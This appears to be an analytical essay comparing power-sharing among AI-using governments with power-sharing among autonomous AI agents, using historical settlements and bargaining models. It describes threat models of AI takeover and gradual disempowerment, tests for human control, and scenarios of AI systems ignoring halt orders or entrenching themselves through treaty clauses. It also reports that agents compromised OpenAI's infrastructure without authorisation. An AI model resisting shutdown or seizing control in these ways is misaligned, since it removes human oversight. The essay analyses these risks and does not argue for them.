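# Sharing Power Between Governments That Use AI and Among Autonomous AI Agents: What Historical Precedents Support

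## The two cases and the ideas needed to compare them

Power-sharing gives each of several rivals a lasting share in decisions or resources. Governments, dynasties and armed movements have tried it, usually because no side would give up what was in dispute and no side could take it without heavy losses. Some held a territory jointly, some took turns in office, and some wrote fixed shares of ministries and revenue into a peace settlement. People who worry about a fight over advanced AI now look to these precedents for ways to avoid one.

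"Rivals sharing control of AI" describes two quite different futures. In the government case, states or firms run by people share control, and each uses AI that acts as those people intend. In the agent case, AI agents that pursue their own goals share control with one another. A precedent can fit one case and be useless for the other. No published work seems to compare the two cases fully, so anyone who tries has to infer a good deal from writing on other subjects, mainly war between states.

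### One data centre, two kinds of rival

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, described very advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center". Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) uses the phrase to discuss whether the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself rules that country. It warns that power could concentrate in either one by default.

Suppose A and B both have a claim on the world's largest data-centre complex, which trains and runs the strongest AI systems, and whoever controls it will soon be far ahead of everyone else. In the government case, A and B might be two states that paid for the complex together but want different things from it, and the systems inside do what their operators ask. In the agent case, people can no longer overrule the systems, and A and B are two AI agents with different goals, each running on part of the hardware and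 wanting the rest. The complex is the same in both cases, but the parties are different kinds of entity. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda on machines that can cooperate, treats the kind of entity involved as one of the basic ways in which cooperation problems vary.

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out many steps towards a goal without a person approving each one. Alignment is how far an AI system's goals match those of the people it is supposed to serve. The agent case applies only to AI agents that are poorly aligned and that those people can no longer stop. Dafoe and colleagues expect machine agents often to act on behalf of particular humans. A negotiating system that a finance ministry sends out and can recall, for example, belongs to the government case, however clever it is. Many arrangements would fall between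 the two cases and need a separate test.

The parties also differ in how long they last. Presidents lose elections, chief executives resign and autocrats die, so the person who signed a deal may not be around to honour it, even though the state or firm continues. An AI agent has no natural lifespan or term of office, and in the agent case, by hypothesis, only another agent could delete or retrain it.

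Governments, firms and autonomous agents also differ in whom they answer to. A government needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and a firm needs staff, investors and the tolerance of regulators. All of these people have leverage, the ability to withhold something another party needs or to make that party worse off. An agent that has escaped its operators' control answers to no electorate or board. It may still need human labour for a while, for example to keep power stations running, which would leave people some leverage, though how much is hard to guess.

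Perhaps the strangest difference is that AI agents can copy themselves. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* argued that an advanced AI which gains resources can run more copies of itself, whereas a person with more food is still one person. The commenter's example was a brilliant hacker who could not fight a cyber war alone but might manage it with 100,000 copies. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but if it is right, a party that can copy itself could undermine any settlement that allocates seats or votes by headcount. Counting all the copies of an agent as one party would fix the seat count, but the copies would still make that party stronger. A government can also copy its AI systems, but not its ministers, army or voters.

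### An early statement of the distinction

The same discussion includes an early attempt to distinguish the two cases. The post itself, *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019), argued that AI could leave one nation or corporation with a large advantage even if no single project leaped ahead. It compared this to the industrial revolution, when rifles improved a little each decade and the countries that could make them conquered much of the world.

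One reader agreed about the countries but objected that concentration of power among countries differs from concentration among AI systems. The reader compared two worlds. In the first, each country has at most a couple of AI systems, and one country's are much better. In the second, each country's economy runs on many systems of varying ability, and one country's are better on average. The reader thought that countries in the second world would probably want to trade and negotiate, and perhaps also conquer each other, and that the systems inside a conquered country would keep some influence. People sometimes argue that power will concentrate among AI systems because it has concentrated among countries or companies, but the reader thought this does not follow.

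The comment's author and exact date remain unconfirmed. The post gives its time of writing as late 2019, and a newsletter of 6 November 2019 links to it, so the comment dates from late 2019 or later. The comment is a remark with no model or data behind it. Its distinction also differs slightly from the one between the government and agent cases, because it is based on how many systems there are and how good they are, not on whether they have goals of their own. But its warning still applies well here, since evidence about how states have divided power among themselves may not apply to AI agents.

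Five years later, *Distinguishing ways AI can be "concentrated"* (Barnett, 2024) split concentration again, into concentration of development, of service provision and of control. Only control determines which case applies. Whether two companies or a thousand build the world's leading systems, those systems could be firmly under the control of the people running the companies or under nobody's control.

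A world can also move from one case to the other. Another comment under the 2019 post describes a future in which people can easily build superhuman systems with the wrong goals but cannot build well-aligned ones. Each system is too weak to take over alone, and each firm deploys more of them because they earn money. At some point their combined power passes a threshold that nobody could have predicted, and a coalition of misaligned AIs ends up in control. This scenario doesn't show how likely such a shift is, but it does mean that a power-sharing deal between two governments could turn into one between their AIs without anyone signing a new agreement.

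### Sharing, taking turns and the stake that will not split

Joint sovereignty, which international lawyers call a condominium, exists where two or more powers hold supreme authority over the same territory or body. It is rare, largely because it lasts only as long as the co-owners keep cooperating. Under rotation, each party holds the whole thing for a set period and then hands it over, as Spain and France have done every six months with a small river island on their border. The two arrangements can be combined, but joint holders have to agree all the time, while parties that rotate have to agree only at the handover. At that point, the party whose turn is next has to rely on the current holder's promise to give up possession.

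Rotation matters most when the stake is indivisible, meaning that each party must have all of it or none. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that many stakes are like this. He allows that a throne might be, but notes that the parties could still pay each other, trade concessions on another issue, draw lots or alternate. Mafia families, he adds, seem to have avoided wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts. The dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian war could in principle have ended with two kings taking turns. Fearon writes that doubtless no one thought to propose this, and that it would have broken too many conventions to work at home, so the obstacle was domestic politics more than the nature of a throne.

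Two AI agents have no public to scandalise, so in this respect rotation might be easier for them than for two governments, though Fearon wrote about states and the extension to AI is an inference. The data-centre complex also looks quite divisible, since the parties could split the chips by number and the running time by the hour. Being ahead may not be divisible, and the difficulty there is whether the parties can trust each other's promises.

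### Why a deal that both sides want can fail

Fearon starts from the fact that fighting is wasteful. In a simple example, two rivals are dividing $100. Either can go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning all the money. War is then worth $30 to each side (half of $100, minus $20), so any split that gives each side between $31 and $69 leaves both better off than fighting. Some such range exists under very broad conditions. A conflict of interest, even a bitter one, therefore does not explain a war. Something has to stop the rivals from reaching or keeping a deal inside the range.

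Fearon finds two convincing explanations for why rational states sometimes go to war. In the first, each side has private information about its strength or resolve and a reason to bluff about it. In the second, the commitment problem, a deal that both sides want fails because one of them will later be able to gain by breaking it.

A simplified version of Fearon's model, with invented numbers, shows how this works in the data-centre dispute. Control of the complex is worth 100 in each of three rounds. A war now would settle all three rounds, and each side would have a 50% chance of winning and lose 10 from the fighting. B therefore expects 0.5 × 300 − 10 = 140 from fighting now. But A is building a second site that B cannot match, and after round one A's chance of winning a war will rise to 90%. A war over the remaining 200 would then be worth only 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10 to B, so A could get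 B to accept a deal worth 10. Even if A gives B all of round one, peace brings B only 100 + 10 = 110, so B fights now to get the expected 140.

Both sides would be better off with a deal that gave B all of round one and 50 from round two. Each would end up with 150, rather than the 140 it expects from war. A might sincerely want to promise this. But in round two, A can expect 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170 from fighting and only 150 from keeping its promise. A would therefore give up at most 30 to avoid a fight, which would bring B's total to only 130, less than the 140 B expects from attacking now.

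The size of the shift does the damage. Had A's chance risen to 70%, B could have counted on 0.3 × 200 − 10 = 50 in the later rounds, or 150 altogether, and would have accepted. Fearon's own model runs for an unlimited number of periods, and there the weakening side attacks whenever

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rising side's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is the other side's cost of war, and δ, a number between 0 and 1, is how much the next period counts compared with the present one. As δ approaches 1, the right-hand side approaches zero, and even a modest shift is enough. Patience makes the weakening side quicker to attack in this model because the winner of a war keeps the prize for good, and the cost of a single war is small compared with an endless stream of gains. This differs from the common assumption that parties with a long future ahead of them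 find it easier to cooperate. An AI agent that never leaves office might be this patient, but it might not be.

In Fearon's account, the two sides understand each other's motives perfectly, and B, the declining side, fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it fears invasion. Fearon was not writing about AI, but his argument implies that good alignment does not remove the commitment problem. If A is a government whose AI systems obey it exactly, A will still be stronger in round two and will still gain by breaking its word.

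Fearon's example is July 1914. German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have been tempted to push there anyway, so the promise was not worth proposing. German leaders also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down, and Fearon concludes that their fear of decline made them more willing to risk war but did not cause it by itself.

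According to anonymous notes on Wikisum, the political scientist Robert Powell's 2006 article *War as a Commitment Problem* drops indivisibility as a separate cause of war, leaving only information and commitment. The data-centre dispute suggests a reason to do so. A coin toss for the whole complex offers the same odds as an evenly matched war and destroys nothing. The rivals don't agree to it because the loser may refuse to hand over the complex.

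*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, applies Fearon's two mechanisms to rivalry over AI and argues that both, especially commitment problems, add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The argument is about states, so it is relevant to the government case. Applying it to bargaining between AI agents requires further argument, because agents may be able to make promises in ways that states cannot.

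Several things could keep the deal between A and B from failing. A could give B an equal share of the second site, so that the odds never shifted. Fearon gives a similar explanation of "compensation", the old diplomatic practice in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. An outside guarantor, a third party strong enough to punish whoever breaks the agreement, could hold A to its word. Where no such party exists, the two might try an enforcing AI, a system they build jointly to carry out or police the terms. A support is any condition that, like these, helped keep a real power-sharing arrangement going.

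Before judging whether a precedent applies, we therefore need to establish who holds control, and then which supports sustained the historical arrangement. We also need to check whether each support exists in the government case and in the agent case, and what could replace any that are missing.

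## How to tell who holds control

An arrangement belongs to the government case if people would get their way when they and their AI wanted different things. While the two agree, outsiders can't easily tell, because a government that commands its AI looks much like one that simply goes along with it. Four tests help to tell them apart:

1. The disagreement test: when people and their AI want different things, whose goals decide what happens?
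2. The withdrawal test: can people take back the AI's authority in time, and at a cost they can bear?
3. The understanding test: do people know enough to judge the AI's advice?
4. The execution test: who would carry out an order that goes against the AI's goals?

These tests are an inference from several strands of writing, not an established standard.

The disagreement test identifies the party that everyone else is bargaining with. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models bargaining between humans and AI, and notes that if AI remains a tool with no goals of its own, the second party is the people who control it. The paper treats an AI system's preferences as a summary of what it reliably does, and makes no claim about what goes on inside it. The same approach works here. Suppose a minister in state A orders the system that schedules A's half of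 the data-centre complex to move a tenth of the chips to medical research, but the system has been using those chips for something else. We can apply the test by checking whether next week's schedule follows the order, without deciding whether the system "wants" anything.

An off switch passes the withdrawal test only if people can use it before the damage becomes permanent and can bear the losses from using it. Suppose that if A removed the scheduling system, it would lose work worth 30 while its staff relearned the job. A's ministers would then put up with decisions that left them less than 30 worse off. The more A relies on the system, the more the system's decisions can differ from what the ministers want, even if the switch works perfectly.

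People also have to know what they are approving. *Who May Command?* (Nguyen, 2026), an opinion article by the head of the Boston Global Forum, describes how a "human in the loop" can end up with no control. The person may not understand the plan, may get more requests than anyone could examine, may be too slow to intervene, or may be given a choice only after the important action has begun. Nguyen considers people in command only if they know what they are delegating, limit its purpose and scope, watch for changes, can step in before anything irreversible happens, and can revoke the authority at once.

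Finally, an order needs someone to carry it out. If the minister orders a shutdown and technicians at the site can open the circuit breakers, people hold control whatever the scheduling system does. If only other AI systems can reach the breakers, who holds control depends on whether those systems would obey. Copies of the scheduling system would probably not help much, since they would have the same goals.

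A dictator whose AI follows every order would pass all four tests. Nguyen warns that human control is different from human freedom, and a very bad arrangement can still count as a government using AI.

### Four arrangements

The table shows how four arrangements do when they work as intended.

| Arrangement | Whose goals decide? | Can people withdraw its authority? | Can people judge it? | Who carries out an order it opposes? |
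|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as adviser | Those of the people it advises | Yes, until they rely on it heavily | Often not | People |
| AI as negotiator under a human mandate | Those of the people who set the mandate | Yes, if they can recall it before it commits them | Only if they can follow the deal | People |
| Jointly built enforcing AI | Those of the parties acting together | Both parties together, neither alone | Only if both can inspect it | The parties together |
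| Agent that holds resources itself | The agent's | Only by seizing what it holds | Possibly, but it makes little difference | Outsiders, if anyone |

An advisory AI has no formal authority, but it can still control policy in practice. Suppose A's ministers ask an AI each month how to divide their chips, and in three years they have never rejected a recommendation. That record could mean either that the advice has been good or that the ministers can't tell good advice from bad. A could find out by slipping in a few deliberately bad recommendations and seeing whether its staff catch them. If they don't, the AI is setting policy, even though the ministers formally approve it.

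An AI negotiator has more discretion. Government A might let its AI bargain with government B's AI on condition that A keeps at least 45% of the chips, that no deal runs for more than a year and that ministers ratify the result. This still counts as power sharing between governments as long as A can recall the negotiator and the ministers understand the deal. In Nguyen's view, a system is not under command if it can widen its own permissions, change its objective, conceal its methods or carry on after people revoke its authority. Both negotiators might also favour a clause that neither government wants, such as one that makes replacing either AI a breach of the agreement. Ministers could ratify that clause without noticing it in a text of several thousand pages, and so give up their power to withdraw.

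The enforcing AI is the hardest to classify because it has to fail the withdrawal test for each government separately. If A could switch it off alone, it would not bind A, and it may have to cut off A's chips while A objects. The tests therefore have to apply to A and B together. If the two governments can jointly inspect, overrule and stop the system, they still hold control, though each has given some up. If they can't, they have created a third party with power over both, and precedents about two rivals no longer apply.

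Someone also has to control the off switch, the logs and the list of permissions. Nguyen warns that if one laboratory, company, ministry or alliance controls them all, the safety system becomes a new centre of unaccountable power. If B controlled them, for example, the enforcing AI would be a weapon for B.

An agent that owns chips, pays its own electricity bill and hires its own contractors fails the tests of disagreement, withdrawal and execution, unless a state could still freeze its accounts or seize its hardware. People might fully understand such an agent and still be unable to control it.

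### Why signatures and legal titles do not settle the matter

If an agent's chips legally belonged to a company whose human directors approved whatever the agent proposed, the agent would hold control, even though humans signed everything. People would still hold control if a law let an AI have a bank account in its own name, but a court could freeze the account and the bank would comply.

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that certain advanced AI systems already act as "de facto centers of power". This is a claim about the systems' function, not about consciousness or legal personhood. Its examples include systems that screen job applicants and decide on loans. These would probably not count as holding control by the four tests, since a bank can replace its loan system. The paper also notes that the legal standards for delegation, reason-giving and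 judicial review still assume a human official. The law might therefore still name an official as the decision-maker long after that official had stopped making the decisions.

Mohseni reports a more hopeful view from the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that the most important safeguard is a law that all parties accept, under which people could live on income from what they own. This only works if someone will enforce the owners' claims. If the courts and police depended on AI systems that would not act against other AI systems, legal ownership would give people very little protection.

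### How control can fade without a seizure of power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control without any AI setting out to take it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people have explicit controls over them, such as votes and consumer choice. They also do so because they need human work and thought to function.
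2. AI becomes a more competitive alternative to people in almost every role, including labour, decision-making, art and companionship, and institutions gradually switch to it.
3. As institutions need people less, both the explicit controls and the pressure to keep people satisfied get weaker.
4. Where an institution already pursues something that people don't want, AI can help it do so more effectively.
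5. Losses in one area lead to losses in others, because economic power shapes culture and politics, and cultural change affects the economy and politics in turn.
6. The loss of human influence eventually becomes, in effect, irreversible.

If this is right, arrangements would probably fail the withdrawal test first, as doing without AI became too expensive. People would then lose their understanding of AI's work as fewer of them kept the skills to check it. There might never be an open disagreement to observe. Institutions might drift with neither people nor AI agents in control, and then there would be no parties to share power.

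*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post replying to the paper, praises it but argues that the paper's routes to disempowerment still rely on AI being misaligned and are much less worrying than AI that actively seeks power. The main disagreement is over whether having every AI do what its own users want would be enough to prevent disempowerment. Such an AI could warn A's ministers that they were losing control, but they might hand over more work anyway because B was doing the same and A could not risk falling behind.

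Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects on sociological grounds that every feedback loop Kulveit and colleagues describe makes things worse, and that their imagined society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In practice people organise, resist and fight over new technology, so society could change course or reverse the slide. This is a good reason not to treat the slide as inevitable, but a weaker reason to feel reassured. Jedlička expects major social conflict and uses historical analogies to illustrate patterns, not to show that opposition would win. Opposition also depends on people keeping some leverage.

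A third answer, which Mohseni attributes to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, is that AI will stay subservient to people however intelligent it becomes, because people set its goals. That would satisfy the disagreement test, but people who set the goals might still fail to understand the results, or find the consequences of changing course too severe.

### An unchanged treaty with different parties

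An invented example shows how power sharing between governments could become power sharing among AI agents. States A and B sign a treaty that sets up a joint council. The council divides the chips equally, approves every large training run and changes its chair every six months. At first, AI systems only draft the council's papers. Later, A's systems negotiate the details with B's, and the council ratifies them. Then both states replace their technicians with AI systems that run the site more cheaply. When the council later orders a halt to a training run, these systems continue the run.

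The treaty is unchanged and the chair still rotates every six months, but the chair no longer controls anything. If A's and B's systems have different goals, those systems are now the real parties to the treaty, and voters cannot remove them.

Several signs would suggest that this was happening:

- The council almost never rejects a recommendation, and the few it rejects soon return in another form.
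- The governments stop rehearsing shutdowns, or each rehearsal costs more than the last.
- When people withdraw one AI system, another AI system takes over the work, and people never do.
- AI systems choose which records people see, or grade each other's work.
- Nobody at the site could still do the job by hand.
- New clauses make it harder to stop or replace an AI system.

Each sign could have an innocent explanation. For example, a council that never rejects a recommendation may have an excellent adviser. The most informative evidence would be a record of what happened after a real order went against what the systems were doing.

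### Where control lies in late 2026

Observers can already look for some of these signs in AI research, because two leading companies have published figures on how much of it they delegate to AI.

In September 2026 Anthropic said that its AI model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). According to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026), Anthropic used a six-level scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. "Leading" is the level below full autonomy, where AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. The 26% figure is for August, up from less than 1% in February, and Anthropic found no fully autonomous work.

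To produce the ratings, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how people and AI did the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the level of automation. The company was therefore using its own AI to report on itself. Even if the figure is accurate, it only measures who does the work, so it doesn't show who would prevail in a disagreement.

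OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, states that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour, but high-level planning was a minimal part of what the agents produced. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. These figures are self-reported too, but they fit the claim that people were still directing the work.

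OpenAI also describes something close to a real withdrawal test. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. People ordered the shutdown and it happened, which is evidence for human control, but they gave the order only after the agents had acted without authorisation.

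In August OpenAI further restricted its Astra model. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that the total fell by about 2%. OpenAI could hold back Astra partly because it had other models to work on.

The restrictions covered training and experiments on the models, so they don't show how much OpenAI's research would suffer without AI's help. OpenAI may be growing more dependent on that help. Several of its teams used to hold office hours to help colleagues fix their experiments. Attendance has fallen this year, and one team has stopped holding sessions. If people lose the habit of solving these problems themselves, taking the agents away will disrupt their work more.

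Understanding looks like the weakest point. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000, go to human reviewers. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published the newest evidence on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the 11-week investigation found that human researchers remain in control and that much of the acceleration comes from their using AI as a research assistant. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR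 attributes most of the acceleration to AI and sees "some signs" that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more.

METR's finding is better evidence of human control than a company's own word, but outsiders can't fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Replying in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing the details could show others how to go faster. He also notes METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

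Who holds control could change quickly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Such a threshold measures speed rather than control, but faster progress gives people less time to check what AI systems are doing and withdraw authority from them. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stands relative to its safety policy.

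## How to find out what kept a historical settlement in place

A precedent's outcome alone doesn't tell us whether the same thing could happen elsewhere. Andorra, for example, has had two princes for more than seven centuries, which shows only that sharing power is possible. To judge whether a settlement could work elsewhere, we need to know who the parties were, what they shared, what each could have done if the deal had failed, and what changed when it ended.

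A condition can be present without helping to keep a settlement in place. The most useful evidence comes from cases where one condition disappeared and the others stayed, because we can then see whether the settlement survived without it.

### Four arrangements taken apart

**Andorra** is a small state in the Pyrenees. In the thirteenth century the bishop of Urgell, to the south, and the count of Foix, to the north, fought over its valleys. In 1278 they agreed to be joint lords. They would collect tribute in alternate years and each appoint officials to judge disputes. The king of Aragon guaranteed the agreement. A second treaty in 1288 barred either lord from building a castle there without the other's consent. The count's share later passed to the kings and then the presidents of France.

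If the deal had failed, either lord could have tried to seize the valleys, but he would have gained only a few thousand herders and made an enemy of his neighbour. The ban on castles also removed the obvious way to prepare. In 1793 revolutionary France renounced its rights as a relic of feudalism, which left the bishop without a partner until Napoleon restored the French share in 1806. Joint lordship returned even though Aragon, which had guaranteed the deal, had long since ceased to be a separate power. At least by then, low stakes seem to explain the arrangement's survival better than the guarantee does. Since the constitution of 1993, the Andorran people have been sovereign, and the two princes, who still share the office, have had mostly ceremonial duties.

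**Schleswig and Holstein** were duchies between Denmark and Germany. Austria and Prussia took them from Denmark in the war of 1864 and held them jointly. Prussia was close by and wanted to annex them, including the harbour at Kiel. Austria was far away and had little use for them, but didn't want Prussia to grow. In August 1865 the two powers agreed that Austria would run Holstein and Prussia would run Schleswig, with joint title to both duchies, but they were at war with each other within a year.

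Austria and Prussia each had a large army to use if their agreement failed, and each had reasons to act quickly. In April 1866 Prussia made an alliance with Italy that would lapse unless war began within three months. Austria needed longer to mobilise, so it couldn't safely wait for Prussia to move first. In June Austria referred the future of Schleswig and Holstein to the assembly of the German Confederation, a league both powers belonged to. Prussia called this a breach of their agreement and marched into Holstein. The assembly voted to mobilise against Prussia, and several German states fought on Austria's side, but Prussia won in seven weeks and took both duchies.

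Splitting the administration didn't save the arrangement because the larger dispute was over which power would lead Germany. A lead in AI may be just as hard to split as leadership of Germany was.

The New Hebrides, a group of Pacific islands that is now Vanuatu, had British and French settlers and missionaries, and neither government wanted the other to annex the islands. A 1906 convention made them a condominium, under joint British and French rule. The two countries duplicated the government, with two resident commissioners, two police forces and two sets of laws, and people called the result "the Pandemonium". The king of Spain chose the first president of their joint court.

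Neither power tried to push the other out, because they had settled their main colonial quarrels in 1904 and wanted each other's support against Germany, which a fight over these islands would have put at risk. The condominium was ended by the islanders, whom the convention had left out and who had been citizens of neither power. They organised a national party, won the 1979 election and became independent in 1980. Some French settlers backed a secessionist revolt on the island of Espiritu Santo. British and French troops did little about it, and the new government had to ask Papua New Guinea for soldiers to end it. The condominium lasted 74 years despite governing badly, so how long an arrangement lasted doesn't show that it worked well.

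**Switzerland** put a seven-member Federal Council in charge in 1848, after a short civil war. Parliament elects the members for four years. Each runs a department, and the seven make major decisions together. The presidency rotates among them every year, and the president chairs the meetings but can't give the other six orders. Rotation is easy because the president has so little extra power that refusing to step down would gain them very little.

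At first the winners of the civil war held all seven council seats. From 1874 voters could demand a referendum on new laws, and the Catholic conservatives used this to block the government until parliament elected one of them to the council in 1891. A Social Democrat followed in 1943. From 1959 the four largest parties shared the seats by an informal formula, which parliament changed in 2003 to give a growing party a second seat. A party outside the council could make governing difficult without taking up arms, and the council could adjust as the parties' strength changed.

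Rotation has also worked with more at stake. *Crafting Peace* (Hartzell and Hoddie, 2007) describes how Colombia's Conservatives and Liberals, after repeated civil wars, agreed in 1957 to alternate the presidency every four years, and did so for sixteen years. The whole presidency changed hands each time, but the parties also split the seats in congress equally, so the party out of the presidency could take part in government and monitor the other.

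These examples are well known partly because they lasted or failed dramatically, so we can't use them to estimate how often power sharing works. For that, we need a large set of settlements that researchers chose without regard to how they turned out.

### What happened after civil wars

Civil wars provide the largest such set. They are an imperfect match for joint sovereignty because one party is usually a government and the other a rebel movement, but they show what happens when armed rivals try to share a state.

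Of the 108 civil wars that stopped at least for a time between 1945 and 1999, Hartzell and Hoddie count 38 that ended in a negotiated settlement. Fighting resumed after 13 of these (34%), compared with 32 of the 55 military victories (58%). Hartzell and Hoddie don't claim that these raw rates prove settlements to be more stable, because the periods of peace differ greatly in length. When the data ended, Greece had been at peace for fifty years and Kosovo for seven months.

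The terms of a settlement may matter more than the fact that the parties signed one. In *Institutionalizing Peace*, Hartzell and Hoddie (2003) distinguish four kinds of power that former enemies can share or divide: political, territorial, military and economic. They studied 38 wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998, using survival analysis, which accounts for how long each peace had lasted and whether it was still holding. The more of the four kinds an agreement covered, the more likely peace was to endure. They argue this is because a rival who shares the cabinet but not the army still has reason to be afraid.

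Implementing the agreement also seems to matter. *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (Hoddie and Hartzell, 2003) examined 16 agreements from 1980 to 1996 with terms on sharing or dividing military power. Peace was significantly more likely to last where the parties fully implemented those terms. Hoddie and Hartzell interpret implementation as a costly signal, because leaders who give up war aims and face down critics on their own side show that they are committed to peace. But with only 16 cases, it's hard to rule out the simpler explanation that parties who already intended to keep the peace were also more likely to implement the terms.

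A larger and newer study, *Building Bridges to Peace* (2024), covers 440 power-sharing agreements. On average, violence became 8% less common and 18% less intense. When political power-sharing was part of a comprehensive agreement that also covered justice and resources, the reductions were 10% and 30%. These effects are useful but modest, and mostly on the intensity of violence.

Averages like these can hide arrangements that work in opposite directions. Johnson, in *Power-sharing, conflict resolution, and the logic of pre-emptive defection*, separates settlements that guarantee rebels a part in government permanently from those that do so only until the next election. The argument for why this matters runs as follows:

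1. A settlement asks rebels to disarm, usually before an election.
2. The government never fully disarms. It also controls public money and institutions, so it will probably win the election.
3. As the election approaches, the rebels can see that they are likely to lose.
4. Their ability to return to war is greatest before they disarm, so if they are going to quit, they should do it early.

Johnson calls this pre-emptive defection, and it can happen even when the government is keeping its word. In Angola in 1992, implementation was on schedule when the first round of the presidential election heavily favoured the government, and the rebel leader Jonas Savimbi went back to war. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, with the rebels as the side that expects to be weaker later.

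To test the argument, Johnson collected 124 settlements from 1975 to 2015, covering 168 pairs of a government and a rebel group. Johnson counted a conflict as over if the group stopped fighting within six months and stayed inactive for at least five years. That happened in 72 pairs. Johnson then used a statistical model to estimate the chance of this outcome for an otherwise average conflict, accounting for national income, the size of the army, the length of the war and other factors.

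| What the settlement provides | Predicted chance that the conflict ends |
|---|---|
| No power-sharing | 58% |
| A coalition that expires after a transition | 22% |
| Lasting constitutional guarantees | 94% |
| Rebel troops join the army, with no share of command | 29% |
| Rebel troops join the army, and their leaders share command | 82% |

The troop figures come from a separate version of the model. They fit the same logic, since rebel leaders who hand over their soldiers without any say in how the army uses them give up their main protection.

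The differences are huge, but we probably shouldn't take the exact figures too seriously, because only about 22 of the 124 settlements included lasting constitutional guarantees. It is also odd that temporary coalitions did so much worse than no power-sharing at all. Johnson's explanation is that the coalition expires just when the rebels need it. Parties may also settle for a temporary coalition when they can't agree on anything permanent, in which case the coalition would reflect a bad relationship rather than cause the next war.

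A five-year test can also miss problems that arise later. Johnson counts Comoros as a success because a permanent system rotated the presidency among its islands. Like most rotation systems, this one was weakest at the handover. In 2018, long after the test period, a referendum allowed the sitting president to seek a second consecutive term, which delayed the next island's turn.

### What selection does to the results

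Governments consider the risk of war when they choose whom to share power with, which could bias the results in either direction.

If governments share power only with groups that could start a serious rebellion, sharing would look less effective than it is, because its partners would be unusually dangerous. Hospital patients are similarly less healthy than other people, even when treatment helps them. If governments instead keep the most dangerous groups out because they fear a coup, sharing would look more effective than it is, because its partners would be the groups least likely to fight anyway.

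Johnson checked whether factors such as national income, the length of the war and the rebels' relative strength predicted which settlements included power-sharing, and found no clear pattern. The check helps, but it can't rule out factors that are hard to measure, such as how tired of war the leaders were.

Wucherpfennig, in *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War*, tackles the problem by modelling the government's choice directly. The government first decides whether to exclude a rival group or give it a fixed share of power. The group then decides whether to fight. If the group is excluded and stays peaceful, it gets nothing. If it fights, it has a probability *p* of winning everything, and fighting costs it *c*. If it accepts a share, it gets

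Ωx

where x is the size of the share and Ω, a number between 0 and 1, measures how credible the promise is. A group facing exclusion fights if *p* is greater than *c*. A group with a share fights only if *p* is greater than *c* + Ωx. Sharing can therefore keep the peace with groups whose strength falls between those two values.

An invented example shows how credibility can decide whether a group fights. A government offers the group a 0.4 share of power, where all of the power is worth 1, and each side loses 0.2 if they fight. With an even chance of winning, the group can expect 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 from war. If it thinks the government has only a 50% chance of keeping its promise, the offer is worth 0.2 and the group fights. If it is certain the government will keep its promise, the offer is worth 0.4 and the group accepts. The government also gains, because it keeps 0.6 instead of the 0.3 it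 could expect from war. An institution that makes the promise believable therefore benefits both sides without increasing the group's share.

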